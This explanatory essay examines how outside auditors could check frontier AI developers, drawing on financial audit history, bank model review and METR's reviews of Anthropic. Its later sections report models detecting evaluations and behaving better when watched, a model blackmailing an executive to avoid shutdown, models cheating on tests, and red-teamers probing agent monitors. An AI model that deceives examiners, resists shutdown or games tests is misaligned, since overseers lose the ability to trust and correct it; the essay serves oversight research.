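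The auditor could check the company's safeguards in the same way. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers (automatic filters) that guard against chemical and biological misuse. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An auditor who regularly compared the number of conversations with the number the filters had screened might catch some such gaps without understanding how the filters work.

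An outsider with no special access can sometimes check whether a developer has kept its safety commitments. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety precautions, ASL-4, by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. A journalist reported in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company had not kept the promise. The journalist found this by comparing the company's documents, including old copies of the policy, which took patience but no knowledge of how to build a model. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the old policy, and later that its current policy did define the abilities that would trigger the fourth level. But the original promise had also included detailed tests for warning signs, which the current policy lacked.

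#### Does the evidence support the claim?

In the invented trial, 25 percent of the people with the model succeeded, against 15 percent of the others. With groups this small, a rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −15 to +35 percentage points. The model might therefore make no difference, or it might raise a novice's chance of success from 15 to 50 percent. The trial was too small to distinguish between these possibilities, so the developer's failure to find a significant difference does not show that the model gives little help.

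A statistician who knew nothing about viruses or AI could find this fault, but other faults would be harder to see. A biologist might notice that the harmless task left out the step at which novices usually fail. Someone who works with language models might notice that the participants had only one hour of practice, or that the company had left on safeguards that a determined person could remove. The auditor needs all three kinds of knowledge, but different people can provide them.

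An auditor who knows less than the developer can still ask useful questions. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic reported that employees thought a new model had made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked how the company had worded the question and how long people had spent answering it. Any careful reader could ask these questions, and a company that had taken the survey seriously could answer them in a paragraph.

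#### Was the practice good enough?

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in success from 15 to 30 percent, the developer would need about 120 people in each group. An auditor can easily calculate this, but would find it much harder to judge whether the developer should have run the larger trial, which might take months and delay the release. To judge that, the auditor would have to know what other tests were available, what the best developers do and how bad an undetected rise of this size would be.

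This question comes closest to justifying Chiodo's rule, because only someone who could have done the work better is likely to know what better work looks like. But expertise alone cannot settle it, because two excellent biologists could agree on every fact about the trial and still disagree about how much extra risk the public should accept. Somebody has to set that limit before an auditor can apply it.

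Real risk reports mix the three questions. The chapter on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight main claims. The report also describes how the company reviews code changes and restricts what its models can reach, and a security auditor with ordinary training could confirm that it does so. Very few people could judge the claim that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. A single audit opinion on the whole chapter would need both kinds of auditor, and readers would need to know who had judged which claims.

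### What examiners missed at Madoff's firm

Bernard Madoff ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying old investors with new investors' money, until he confessed in December 2008. He claimed to buy shares in large companies and limit the risk with options, but he made up the trades. In August 2009, the SEC's inspector general published a long report on why the agency had failed to catch him.

Between 1992 and 2008 the SEC received six substantial complaints about Madoff, and its staff carried out three examinations and two investigations. They never verified through an independent third party that he was trading. Examiners once asked a financial institution that Madoff claimed to use for clearing his trades, but did not follow up when it replied that there had been no transactions. The Depository Trust Company, which holds shares on behalf of US brokers, could have told them whether he was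 trading. The statements for one client's account showed about $2.5 billion of shares at the end of January 2005. The depository's records, which the inspector general's office obtained later, showed that Madoff's firm held less than $18 million of such shares on that date.

SEC staff came close to uncovering Madoff's fraud several times. In 2004, examiners drafted a letter asking the industry's self-regulatory body for independent records of the trades, but did not send it because they thought the data would take too long to review. In May 2006, Madoff gave SEC lawyers the number of his account at the depository. The lawyers did not check the account, though Madoff later told the inspector general that he had expected them to call the depository and expose him.

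The Madoff case supports the argument for less expert auditors in one respect. The decisive check was a request for a record that any trainee accountant could have compared with Madoff's statements, without knowing anything about options. Confirming a figure with someone other than the client is one of the first things auditors learn.

Still, inexperience explains much of the failure. One examination team was all lawyers, and one member said they had little experience of trading in shares and options. In the 2006 investigation, most of the work fell to a lawyer who had joined the SEC 19 months earlier and had never led an investigation. The staff looked mainly for lesser offences, such as trading ahead of customers, and accepted explanations that contradicted one another. They could have carried out the simple check, but they did not understand why it was the most important one.

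Harry Markopolos, who had worked with options, recognized the fraud. In 2005 he sent the SEC a paper listing about 30 warning signs. One was that there were too few options in the market for Madoff to be following the strategy he claimed to use. SEC staff discounted the paper partly because Markopolos neither worked for Madoff nor invested with him. An expert had raised the right question, but the staff lacked either the knowledge or the will to pursue it.

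Experience with fraud would have helped more than expertise in the strategy Madoff claimed to use. AI auditors could also learn to check claims with independent sources. For example, a cloud provider's records might confirm how much computing power a developer had used. But many claims about a model's behaviour can't be checked with an independent source like the depository, so AI auditors will more often have to judge the evidence themselves.

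### Effective challenge inside banks

Banks use mathematical models to set prices, approve loans and estimate losses, and a mistake in a model can cost billions. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on how banks should control this risk. Its central idea was effective challenge, which the regulators described as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limitations and get it changed.

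Effective challenge depends on reviewers who gain nothing from approving the model, know enough to criticise it, and have the standing to make its builders respond. The regulators asked for informed reviewers, which is a lower standard than knowing as much as the builders. They also accepted that banks buy models from suppliers that keep the code secret. They expected these banks to rely more on changing the inputs to see how the results moved, and on comparing the results with those of other models.

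Reviewers normally first ask whether a model's design makes sense and suits its purpose. They then check that staff have implemented it correctly and compare its predictions with what later happened. A reviewer who could not have invented a model of mortgage defaults can still find that it predicted a default rate of 2 percent when 4 percent of borrowers defaulted.

Reviewers with the right training can also miss easy errors. In early 2012, JPMorgan adopted a new model for measuring risk in a London trading portfolio, and the measured risk fell by about half. The bank's review group had approved the model after only limited testing against past results, and the trading unit had urged it to hurry. The bank later found that a spreadsheet used in the calculation divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the result. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year.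 The reviewers had enough expertise to find the mistake, but too little time and authority to insist on looking for it.

US bank regulators have not extended this kind of review to the newest AI. Michelle Bowman, who oversees supervision at the Federal Reserve, said in May 2026 that the agencies had recently amended their guidance to clarify that it does not apply to generative AI or to agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026) reports that she wanted supervisors to keep adapting as the technology changes. Banks still have to manage the risks, as *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) points out. According to Stanley, regulators have signalled that AI is moving too fast for definitive guidance to be practical.

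The regulators who devised bank model review do not currently apply their guidance to systems like Claude or GPT, which matters for anyone recommending it as a template for AI. They may yet write something suitable. The three conditions for effective challenge do not depend on the kind of model, so AI developers could adopt them now. It is harder to decide how informed a reviewer of a frontier model has to be.

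### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's August risk report. The reviews are the best available evidence of what outsiders can do at a frontier developer. But METR's staff specialize in evaluating AI, so the reviews test whether a small team of specialists can check a large company. They are much weaker evidence about whether a team without that expertise could.

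In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered the chapter on misalignment. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. METR questioned some of the company's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

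The disagreement in November was more important. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and its own AI development easier to monitor, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* In August the company did not believe it had reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also thought the public report understated how fast progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

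METR based this view on its 11-week assessment of the pace of Anthropic's research. It estimated that the pace had doubled, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Using Anthropic's own index of test scores, METR found that the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Since the difference came from access to more data, a less expert auditor with the same data might have found it too.

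Explaining the acceleration took more skill. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause, and estimated that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, because they had answered quickly and because speeding up an employee does not speed up the whole company by as much. If coding takes half the time of a research project and AI makes the coding 12 times faster, the project still takes 54 percent as long as before, so its overall speed less than doubles.

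METR had already found similar weaknesses in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May. It concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low, and criticized the size and framing of a survey, among other things. At the time, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines they had discussed. A small team can therefore get a frontier developer to change its account of the evidence, at least when the developer has invited the team in.

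The autumn assessment also shows how much a small team depends on the company. METR conducted about 15 interviews, which by agreement left out particularly sensitive topics. It worked most closely with two Anthropic employees, whom it believed to be the company's leading experts on measuring the acceleration. They met METR's staff often, collected data and did some of the analysis. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of this help. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

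Even specialists with 11 weeks and unusual access had this problem of not knowing what to ask. The case supports Chiodo on this point, because a team of generalists would have depended even more on the two employees and been less able to tell when a new detail should change the answer.

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to speed up, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Heavy redaction therefore makes an auditor's expertise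 more important, because readers who cannot see the evidence cannot use it to correct the auditor's mistakes.

An audit can also help regardless of the auditor's skill. In August, Anthropic found the fourth of its hacking incidents while collecting transcripts to give METR. Its earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. While preparing for an audit, a company can discover things it had overlooked, as accountants' clients often do when they gather their receipts.

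One or two specialists can sometimes find a lot. In March, a METR employee who had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents reported several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee found a number of vulnerabilities. These specialists had an easier task than an auditor who has to certify that a system is secure, because an attacker needs to find only one way in. But the exercises suggest that an outside team can be useful without being nearly as large as the developer.

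### Finding and paying the specialists

Auditors compete for staff with the companies they audit. OpenAI's stock awards reportedly averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Most US civil servants earn less than $200,000 a year under the standard federal pay scale, though some financial regulators have their own, higher scales. A nonprofit can pay more than the government but still far less than OpenAI.

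Some people accept lower pay because they believe in the work, and METR has recruited strong researchers this way. Staffing a whole profession with such people is harder, especially if several states and the federal government all start requiring audits at once. Even a small auditor needs good security staff as well as good researchers if it holds a frontier developer's secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its computer systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information.

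Many of the people most qualified to audit frontier developers used to work for them and still own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues worry that excluding all of these people would leave too few auditors. They suggest that a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question, disclosing any shares, while someone without a stake leads the audit. This would bring in current knowledge without letting a former employee decide what the audit covers. However, a lead auditor who knows much less than the subcontractor may sign off on whatever the subcontractor concludes.

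Dividing an audit's questions between generalists and specialists would make better use of the available specialists. Suppose an audit takes 10,000 hours, of which 6,000 are spent checking records, access controls and whether staff followed the company's procedures. If generalists did that part, the same specialists could cover two and a half times as many audits. The specialists would also need some time to plan the generalists' checks, because skilled staff can still fail to choose the right check, as the SEC's staff did with Madoff. It would probably be a mistake to let generalists start alone and ask for help when they felt they needed it.

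Audit firms could train people on the job, as accounting firms do. A new auditor might start by matching test records with published results, then repeat simple tests under supervision, and later judge whether a test was suitable. This training takes years in accounting, but AI methods may change within months, so trainees would need to spend part of their time close to current research, perhaps on temporary placements at companies they do not audit.

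### AI tools for auditors

Auditors can also use AI to read more than they could alone. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning. METR reported that the review found many cases of the model cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming on the tests.

Anthropic did something similar on a much larger scale after it discovered the fourth hacking incident. It automatically searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The two stages found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. At one minute per flagged transcript, a person working full time would need about 77 years to read them all.

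Such tools could narrow the expertise gap more directly. An accountant could ask a model to explain a training log, list what usually goes wrong at that stage of development and suggest questions for the engineers. This might have prompted the question about reworded test items. The accountant would still struggle to notice errors in the model's explanation, and a confident explanation may discourage further questions.

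Auditors need to test their tools, for example by planting errors. If an auditor alters 100 records and the tool finds 80 of them, it probably misses about a fifth of errors like those. The test gives little idea of how often the tool would miss kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, so someone with experience still has to imagine what could go wrong.

A tool also cannot find problems in records it never receives. Anthropic's first search for hacking incidents used AI agents and missed a set of transcripts in which Claude had internet access. An auditor should therefore check the list of records against another source, such as the logs of the computers that ran the tests, before relying on a search that found no problems. A generalist could do this check because it is ordinary audit work.

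If an auditor uses the developer's own model, a flaw in the model that the developer missed could also affect the audit. Claude's review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment, included in the August report, may contain good criticisms, but it has this weakness. An auditor could use another company's model, but sending Anthropic's secrets to a competitor's servers would create a security problem. Running an openly available model on the auditor's own computers would avoid that problem, but the model would be less capable. Brundage and colleagues want any automated audit procedure to be auditable too, so that a second auditor could rerun it and find what the first one missed.

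## Whether an AI system can be checked the way accounts can

Company accounts give auditors unusually good evidence. Agreed rules determine whether a figure is correct. Banks and customers keep their own records, which should match the company's. The entries don't change when an auditor looks at them, so a sample can represent the rest. The accounts also cover a year that is already over. AI systems have some of these features in a weaker form and lack others.

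### Rules for a right answer

Before the stock market crash of 1929, US companies had few common rules for reporting their finances. As the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly recounts in *One Year Later* (2025), a private body, the American Institute of Accountants, then proposed "generally accepted accounting principles". It standardised methods that businesses had worked out over centuries to track their own money. In 1933 and 1934 Congress required companies selling securities to the public to register and report their finances truthfully in a standard format, but left the details to the accountants. Committees of accountants settled questions one at a time until the Financial Accounting Standards Board took over in 1973, 44 years after the crash.

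O'Reilly wants AI companies to follow the same route towards "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles". They would first disclose the measurements they already use to run and control their systems. A new organisation would turn the best of these into standards, and the law would require companies to register and report. O'Reilly suspects that if investors and the public had comparable figures, they would oversee AI companies far more extensively than any central auditing agency could.

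O'Reilly co-directs the AI Disclosures Project, which began promoting this plan in 2024. A year later the project admitted that it had made little progress at first because it struggled to find a standard language for such a new technology. It turned instead to the logs and monitoring dashboards that technology companies already keep, which auditors could use before anyone agreed on principles.

Accountants in the 1930s had centuries of practice to choose from, and they measured everything in money, so they could add the value of a factory to a bank balance and subtract a debt. Nobody knows how to combine a risk of cyberattacks with a risk of emotional dependence in this way, so an AI standard will probably have to treat each risk separately.

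*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that any fixed list of AI standards would soon be out of date. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to read and produce images. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT showed that people could use text-only models to carry out multi-step plans, which no earlier internal audit had tested for. A rule that sets a maximum risk score also gives companies a reason to get as close to the maximum as they can.

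Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board that would keep revising the standards for AI audits. Its members would come from industry, audit firms, government and the groups that AI affects. The board would rely mainly on principles, such as openness about how a company trained a model, and add detailed rules where necessary. They leave its funding and structure for others to negotiate.

Manheim and colleagues compare the board to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which issues guidance when new accounting problems come up. The comparison is slightly off, because the accounting board writes rules for accounts, not for auditors. AI needs both kinds of rules, since rules for auditors might specify how many tests to run and what to put in the report, but would not specify how much risk is too much. Manheim and colleagues give two different answers about who should decide that. At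 one point they leave requirements to regulators and the public, and at another they want standard-setters to define tests that a model must pass before release.

When a company corrects an error during a financial audit, the auditor tells the board's audit committee, but the public usually sees only the corrected accounts. This works because replacing a wrong figure with the right one fixes the error. But training an AI model to refuse one dangerous request may leave the underlying fault in place, so Manheim and colleagues want auditors to report the original failure even if the company dealt with it before release.

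### AI standards in late 2026

Governments published a lot of guidance in 2026, but most of it is voluntary, and little of it would let an auditor determine whether a model is safe enough.

In July, a network of government AI institutes from ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan, completed its first joint guidance on how to evaluate models, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute. In October, the institute announced further work on technical practices for developers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It said these practices could later inform formal standards, but that it was not seeking to impose requirements. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that US agencies had issued ten voluntary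 practices for incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing.

India's guidelines of November 4 are closer to an auditor's manual. According to Legal 500's *CERT-In’s AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026), they sort AI systems into four tiers of risk by scoring eight factors from one to four. One factor is how well anyone can assess the system, so a system that is hard to check may need a stricter audit. The guidelines leave it unclear whether all their provisions are enforceable. A week later, Australia announced that it would make safety and security standards compulsory for frontier developers and create a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Australia has not yet said which companies and models would be covered.

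US states with frontier AI laws rely heavily on standards that the companies write. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's transparency law, SB 53, explains that the law leaves developers to design their own risk management and lets government bodies verify their claims. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed a developer's safety framework must be.

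Companies can also be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. But Brown (2026) points out in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that a company with excellent paperwork can still deploy a biased hiring model. Shea Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells AI audits.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that cover whole AI systems, found that more than 66 percent were only concepts or proposals. Over half of the documents reviewed did not specify the auditor's role. The review concluded that the audits looked more like evaluations than formal audits.

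### Asking someone outside the company

If a company says it has $50 million in the bank, its auditor can ask the bank. The bank gains nothing from supporting a false figure and has its own reasons for keeping accurate records. US auditors learned the value of asking outsiders after McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, was found in 1938 to have invented about $19 million of stock and customer debts. Its auditors had mostly trusted the company's paperwork. The next year the profession made it normal practice to contact clients' customers and watch clients count their stock.

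The German payments company Wirecard shows how this check can fail. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its total assets, probably did not exist. Wirecard had claimed that trustees held the money in bank accounts in Asia. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years. The *Financial Times* reported that from 2016 to 2018 EY did not ask a bank in Singapore directly whether it held large sums for Wirecard, but relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts after two banks in the Philippines said that documents about Wirecard's supposed accounts there were false. Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

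EY called the Wirecard case an elaborate fraud with participants around the world. That may explain why the documents looked convincing, but EY could easily have asked the Singapore bank. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new listed clients and certain others.

An auditor should send a confirmation request directly to the bank, at an address the auditor has found independently, and the bank should reply directly to the auditor. If the client or its associates carry the messages, they can change them. AVERI's pilot with Google had a mild form of this weakness, because AVERI relied on Google's services to verify the hardware on which it tested Google's model.

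Outside parties could confirm some of what an AI developer says:

| Claim | Who could confirm it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A training run used less than a set amount of computing power | The cloud provider, from its usage records | Computing power from other suppliers or the developer's own data centres |
| An outside laboratory found that the model gave novices little help | The laboratory | Whether the trial was large and realistic enough |
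| A model that escaped its test environment did no damage | The organisations whose systems it entered | Damage that nobody noticed |
| The model on sale behaves like the one the auditor tested | Customers, by running the same tests through ordinary accounts | Rare behaviour, and later changes |
| The model has no hidden dangerous abilities | Nobody | Any ability that no test has drawn out |

The outsiders also vary in how independent they are. Amazon and Google supply computing power to Anthropic and have invested in it, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so there is no outside cloud provider to ask.

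Accountants can also check whether a company's records agree with one another. Bookkeepers record each transaction twice, once for what the company received and once for what it gave up, so hiding a false entry usually takes a second false entry. Something similar might work for computing power. A developer with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its logs record only 65 million hours of training, research, customer use and idle time, the auditor can ask about the other 7 million. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, so 7 million missing hours could hide a substantial training run.

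No outside party has a record of how a model will behave, but an auditor can test the model directly. In one respect this is better than anything available to an accountant, because the test can be repeated. An auditor with a stored copy of the model can ask it the same question a thousand times, then change one word and ask again, while an accountant can't rerun a company's last financial year to see whether the sales come out the same.

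### What 59 clean entries prove

An auditor cannot check a million invoices, but can check a random sample. Suppose the auditor picks 59 at random, compares each with the delivery records and finds no errors. If 5 percent of all the invoices were wrong, each one picked would have a 95 percent chance of being right, and the chance that all 59 were right would be 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or about 0.048. A higher error rate would make that result even less likely, so the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the invoices are wrong.

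The total number of invoices hardly matters, so a sample of 59 would also be enough for a hundred million. If one of the sampled invoices were wrong, the auditor would need a sample of 93, with no other errors, to reach the same conclusion.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises any wrong invoice and picks at random from a complete list, so it does not work if a company keeps its false invoices off the list. It also assumes that the invoices stay the same between the check and when someone relies on the result. It counts every error equally, whether the error is for $10 or $10 million.

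Accountants can get around the last problem by examining every very large item and sampling the rest by the dollar instead of by the invoice. This makes a $1 million invoice a thousand times as likely to be picked as a $1,000 one. The amount is written on each invoice, so they know before they start where the serious errors could be.

Sampling should work well for some parts of an AI audit. If a company says that two engineers approve every change to its safety filters, an auditor can list the changes, pick 59 and look for both approvals. Each change either has them or doesn't, and reading the record does not alter it.

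Sampling is much less useful for dangerous behaviour, because the failures that matter most may be extremely rare. To be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below a given level, an auditor needs a random sample of about three divided by that level, with no errors in it. That means 299 items for a rate of 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. If a model has 100 million conversations a day and gives someone serious help with a weapon in one out of every ten million, it does so ten times a day. Ruling out a failure rate that high with the same confidence would take a random sample of about 30 million conversations with no failures.

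Software could read 30 million conversations. Anthropic searched far more transcripts than this for its hacking incidents, but it looked for traces such as web addresses, which are easier to recognise than subtly dangerous advice. If the software raised a false alarm in one conversation in a thousand, it would produce 30,000 false alarms, and people would have to sort the real cases from these. If it also missed half of the real cases, the auditor would need twice as many conversations.

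An auditor could concentrate on conversations about dangerous subjects, much as an accountant concentrates on large invoices. But the auditor would have to guess which conversations to check, because a harmful request may look like an ordinary question about chemistry.

Attackers also search for wording that gets past a safeguard, so they are not a random sample of users. Once one of them posts such wording online, thousands of others can use it. A failure rate of one in ten million among last month's users is therefore a poor guide to future failures, so auditors also need people who deliberately attack the model, a practice known as red-teaming. Red-teamers can prove that a weakness exists, but if they find none, there is no formula for calculating from that result how likely the model is to fail.

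A model's failure rate can change when people ask it a different mix of questions, even if the model stays the same. Suppose it gives bad answers to 30 percent of questions about drug interactions and 0.5 percent of other questions. If 2 percent of questions are about drug interactions, the overall failure rate is about 1.1 percent. If a pharmacy chain adopts the model and that share rises to 20 percent, the failure rate becomes 6.4 percent. An auditor who sampled the earlier questions and reported a rate below 5 percent would have been right at the time.

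Finally, a model may answer the same question differently each time. A request that produces a dangerous answer one time in ten will look safe in 90 percent of single trials. Brown acknowledges that auditors have not settled how many runs make a sufficient sample or how to decide which variations are material. AI auditors can still report a failure rate for a stated set of questions on a stated date, but they cannot assume the same rate for the questions people ask later.

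### Models that react to the examiner

Company managers may lie to an auditor, but the entries in their books do not change according to who reads them. A capable AI model can detect clues about who is using it and why, and adjust its answers accordingly. The model capability gap is the difference in ability between an AI system and the people examining it. It is separate from the expertise gap, because even the engineers who built a model may be worse than it at some of the tasks they want to test.

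When the gap is wide, examiners may not recognise a bad answer. If a model writes a long program with a subtle flaw, examiners who find no errors in a sample of its work may have missed the flaw.

A model may also detect that it is being examined. *User awareness in frontier models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues that the nonprofit Transluce published in August 2026, tested whether models respond differently to different people. The researchers invented or borrowed 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They gave Claude each user's name, email address and occupation as background, then set it the same tasks, none of which depended on who was asking. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chances of solving hard problems, grade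 other answers, and respond to borderline harmful requests.

Claude's answers shifted slightly for the well-known people in AI. On average, its confidence that it would act as it predicted was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users, its estimated chance of solving a problem was 1.5 points lower, and its marks out of 10 for answers were 0.11 lower. The shifts were much larger for a few safety researchers. For one of them, Claude's confidence that it would act as it predicted fell by 5 points, far outside the range for ordinary users. Claude was also less suspicious of borderline requests from some well-known people and more suspicious of those from others.

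The researchers then compared one prominent person with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of the models, by a statistically significant amount in 16. Some older models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning, but the newest Claude and GPT models hardly ever did, although their behaviour still shifted. An auditor therefore usually can't tell from these newer models' reasoning whether they have recognised someone. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve this.

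The average shifts are too small to change the result of most audits. The tasks mainly measured models' answers to fixed questions, not their performance in critical work, and the well-known group was deliberately weighted towards safety researchers. When Zhong and colleagues repeated the experiment on a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, the average shifts mostly went the same way, but different people caused the largest ones. Early trials on some more objective tasks found no effect, and three of four detailed marking guides removed the difference in grades. The researchers think it very unlikely that any company deliberately trained its models to do this. The evidence that models can recognise an examiner is more worrying than anything they did with that knowledge.

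Other experiments found larger differences when a model could tell that it was in a test. In one simulated scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never threatened to blackmail the executive who was about to shut it down. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns that they associated with ideas such as "fake" and "fictional", the model sometimes did, according to NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching*. In November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) described a test that tempted models to cheat. Adding one line to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of its behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 percent to 7 percent, while the previous version's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work is very tentative, according to peralice, and the comparison used a single test.

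A larger sample does not help with this problem. If a model cheats 7 percent of the time when it recognises a test and 34 percent when it doesn't, an auditor who runs ten thousand recognisable tests will measure the 7 percent rate precisely but miss the 34 percent rate. Anthropic acknowledges on its research blog that a model may behave differently if it recognises an evaluation. It chose its main examples from transcripts in which the model did not mention a test, but described this precaution as far from enough.

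Chiodo would sample a model's behaviour when nothing signals that it is being watched. This might mean testing through ordinary customer accounts, or reading real conversations with users' details removed. Steinhardt objected that a random sample of conversations can't be used to anticipate new problems. Both points seem right, since real conversations would show whether the model behaves worse outside the laboratory, but only artificial tests can show how it responds to situations that have not yet arisen.

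AI auditors could also test a model while suppressing its awareness of the test, as in the blackmail experiment. Financial auditors can't do this to the managers of a company they audit. But AI auditors would need access to the model's inner workings, and would have to trust that the researchers had found all the relevant patterns and disturbed nothing else.

Repeated audits might make the problem worse. Manheim and colleagues warn that a company that keeps testing its models against simple audits could end up with models that have learned to deceive the auditor. For this reason they want auditors to stay out of development, but they also want auditors to examine models during training. An auditor could do both by keeping the test questions secret and reporting only the general kind of failure until the final version is ready.

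### Annual opinions and monthly models

The largest US companies publish audited accounts within 60 days of their financial year-end. Most companies change slowly enough that last year's accounts are a fair guide to this year's business.

AI models do not last as long. Zhong and colleagues' experiments covered five numbered versions of GPT-5, the first of which OpenAI had released only in August 2025. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and by November 11 peralice was testing version 5.2. Developers also adjust filters, instructions and connected software without changing the version number. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

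Suppose a developer releases a new version every ten weeks. An auditor examines the version on sale at the end of December and reports at the end of February. By the following December the developer has released five more versions, and its customers have spent most of the year using versions that the auditor did not examine.

The auditor could rerun a set of automated tests on each version, which might take a few days. The tests would catch a known weakness that had returned, but they would be less likely to catch a new ability, because nobody would have written a test for it yet. Each repetition also gives the company another chance to learn the questions.

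The way accountants test a company's controls offers a better answer. They check whether the procedures that produce the figures are reliable, as well as whether the figures were right on December 31. An AI auditor could check whether the developer ran its full set of safety tests before each of the five releases, who had the authority to delay a release, and whether anyone overruled them. With only five releases, the auditor could check every one instead of a sample. The conclusion would carry over to the next version as long as the company kept to the same procedures, although a bad model can still get through sound procedures.

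### Whether only the criteria are missing

Brown thinks critics overstate the differences between AI systems and balance sheets. Auditors already check many things besides accounts, such as companies' greenhouse gas emissions and computer security. They do so under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. It sets out who is responsible for the claim, who measures it, who checks it and who relies on the result. The subject can change over time, but the auditor needs a definite claim, enough evidence, and criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable.

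An auditor can check that a named version of a hiring system selected men and women at rates within five percentage points of each other over a stated period, but cannot check the claim that the system is fair. If the company changes the system in March, the auditor's conclusion about February still holds.

Brown's best evidence comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to have independent audits whose scope includes their recommendation algorithms. The European Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000 and asked for reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels. According to Brown, the large accounting firms handled procedural questions well, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk, but struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved. Brown concludes that the audit framework was ready but almost no criteria existed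 for judging algorithms, so each firm had to develop its own from the text of the law.

BABL AI has an interest in this conclusion because it sells audits of this kind and took part in the campaign that urged the Commission to adopt the standard. The evidence still supports much of the argument. Lawmakers do not need new rules for how an auditor reports a conclusion or documents the work.

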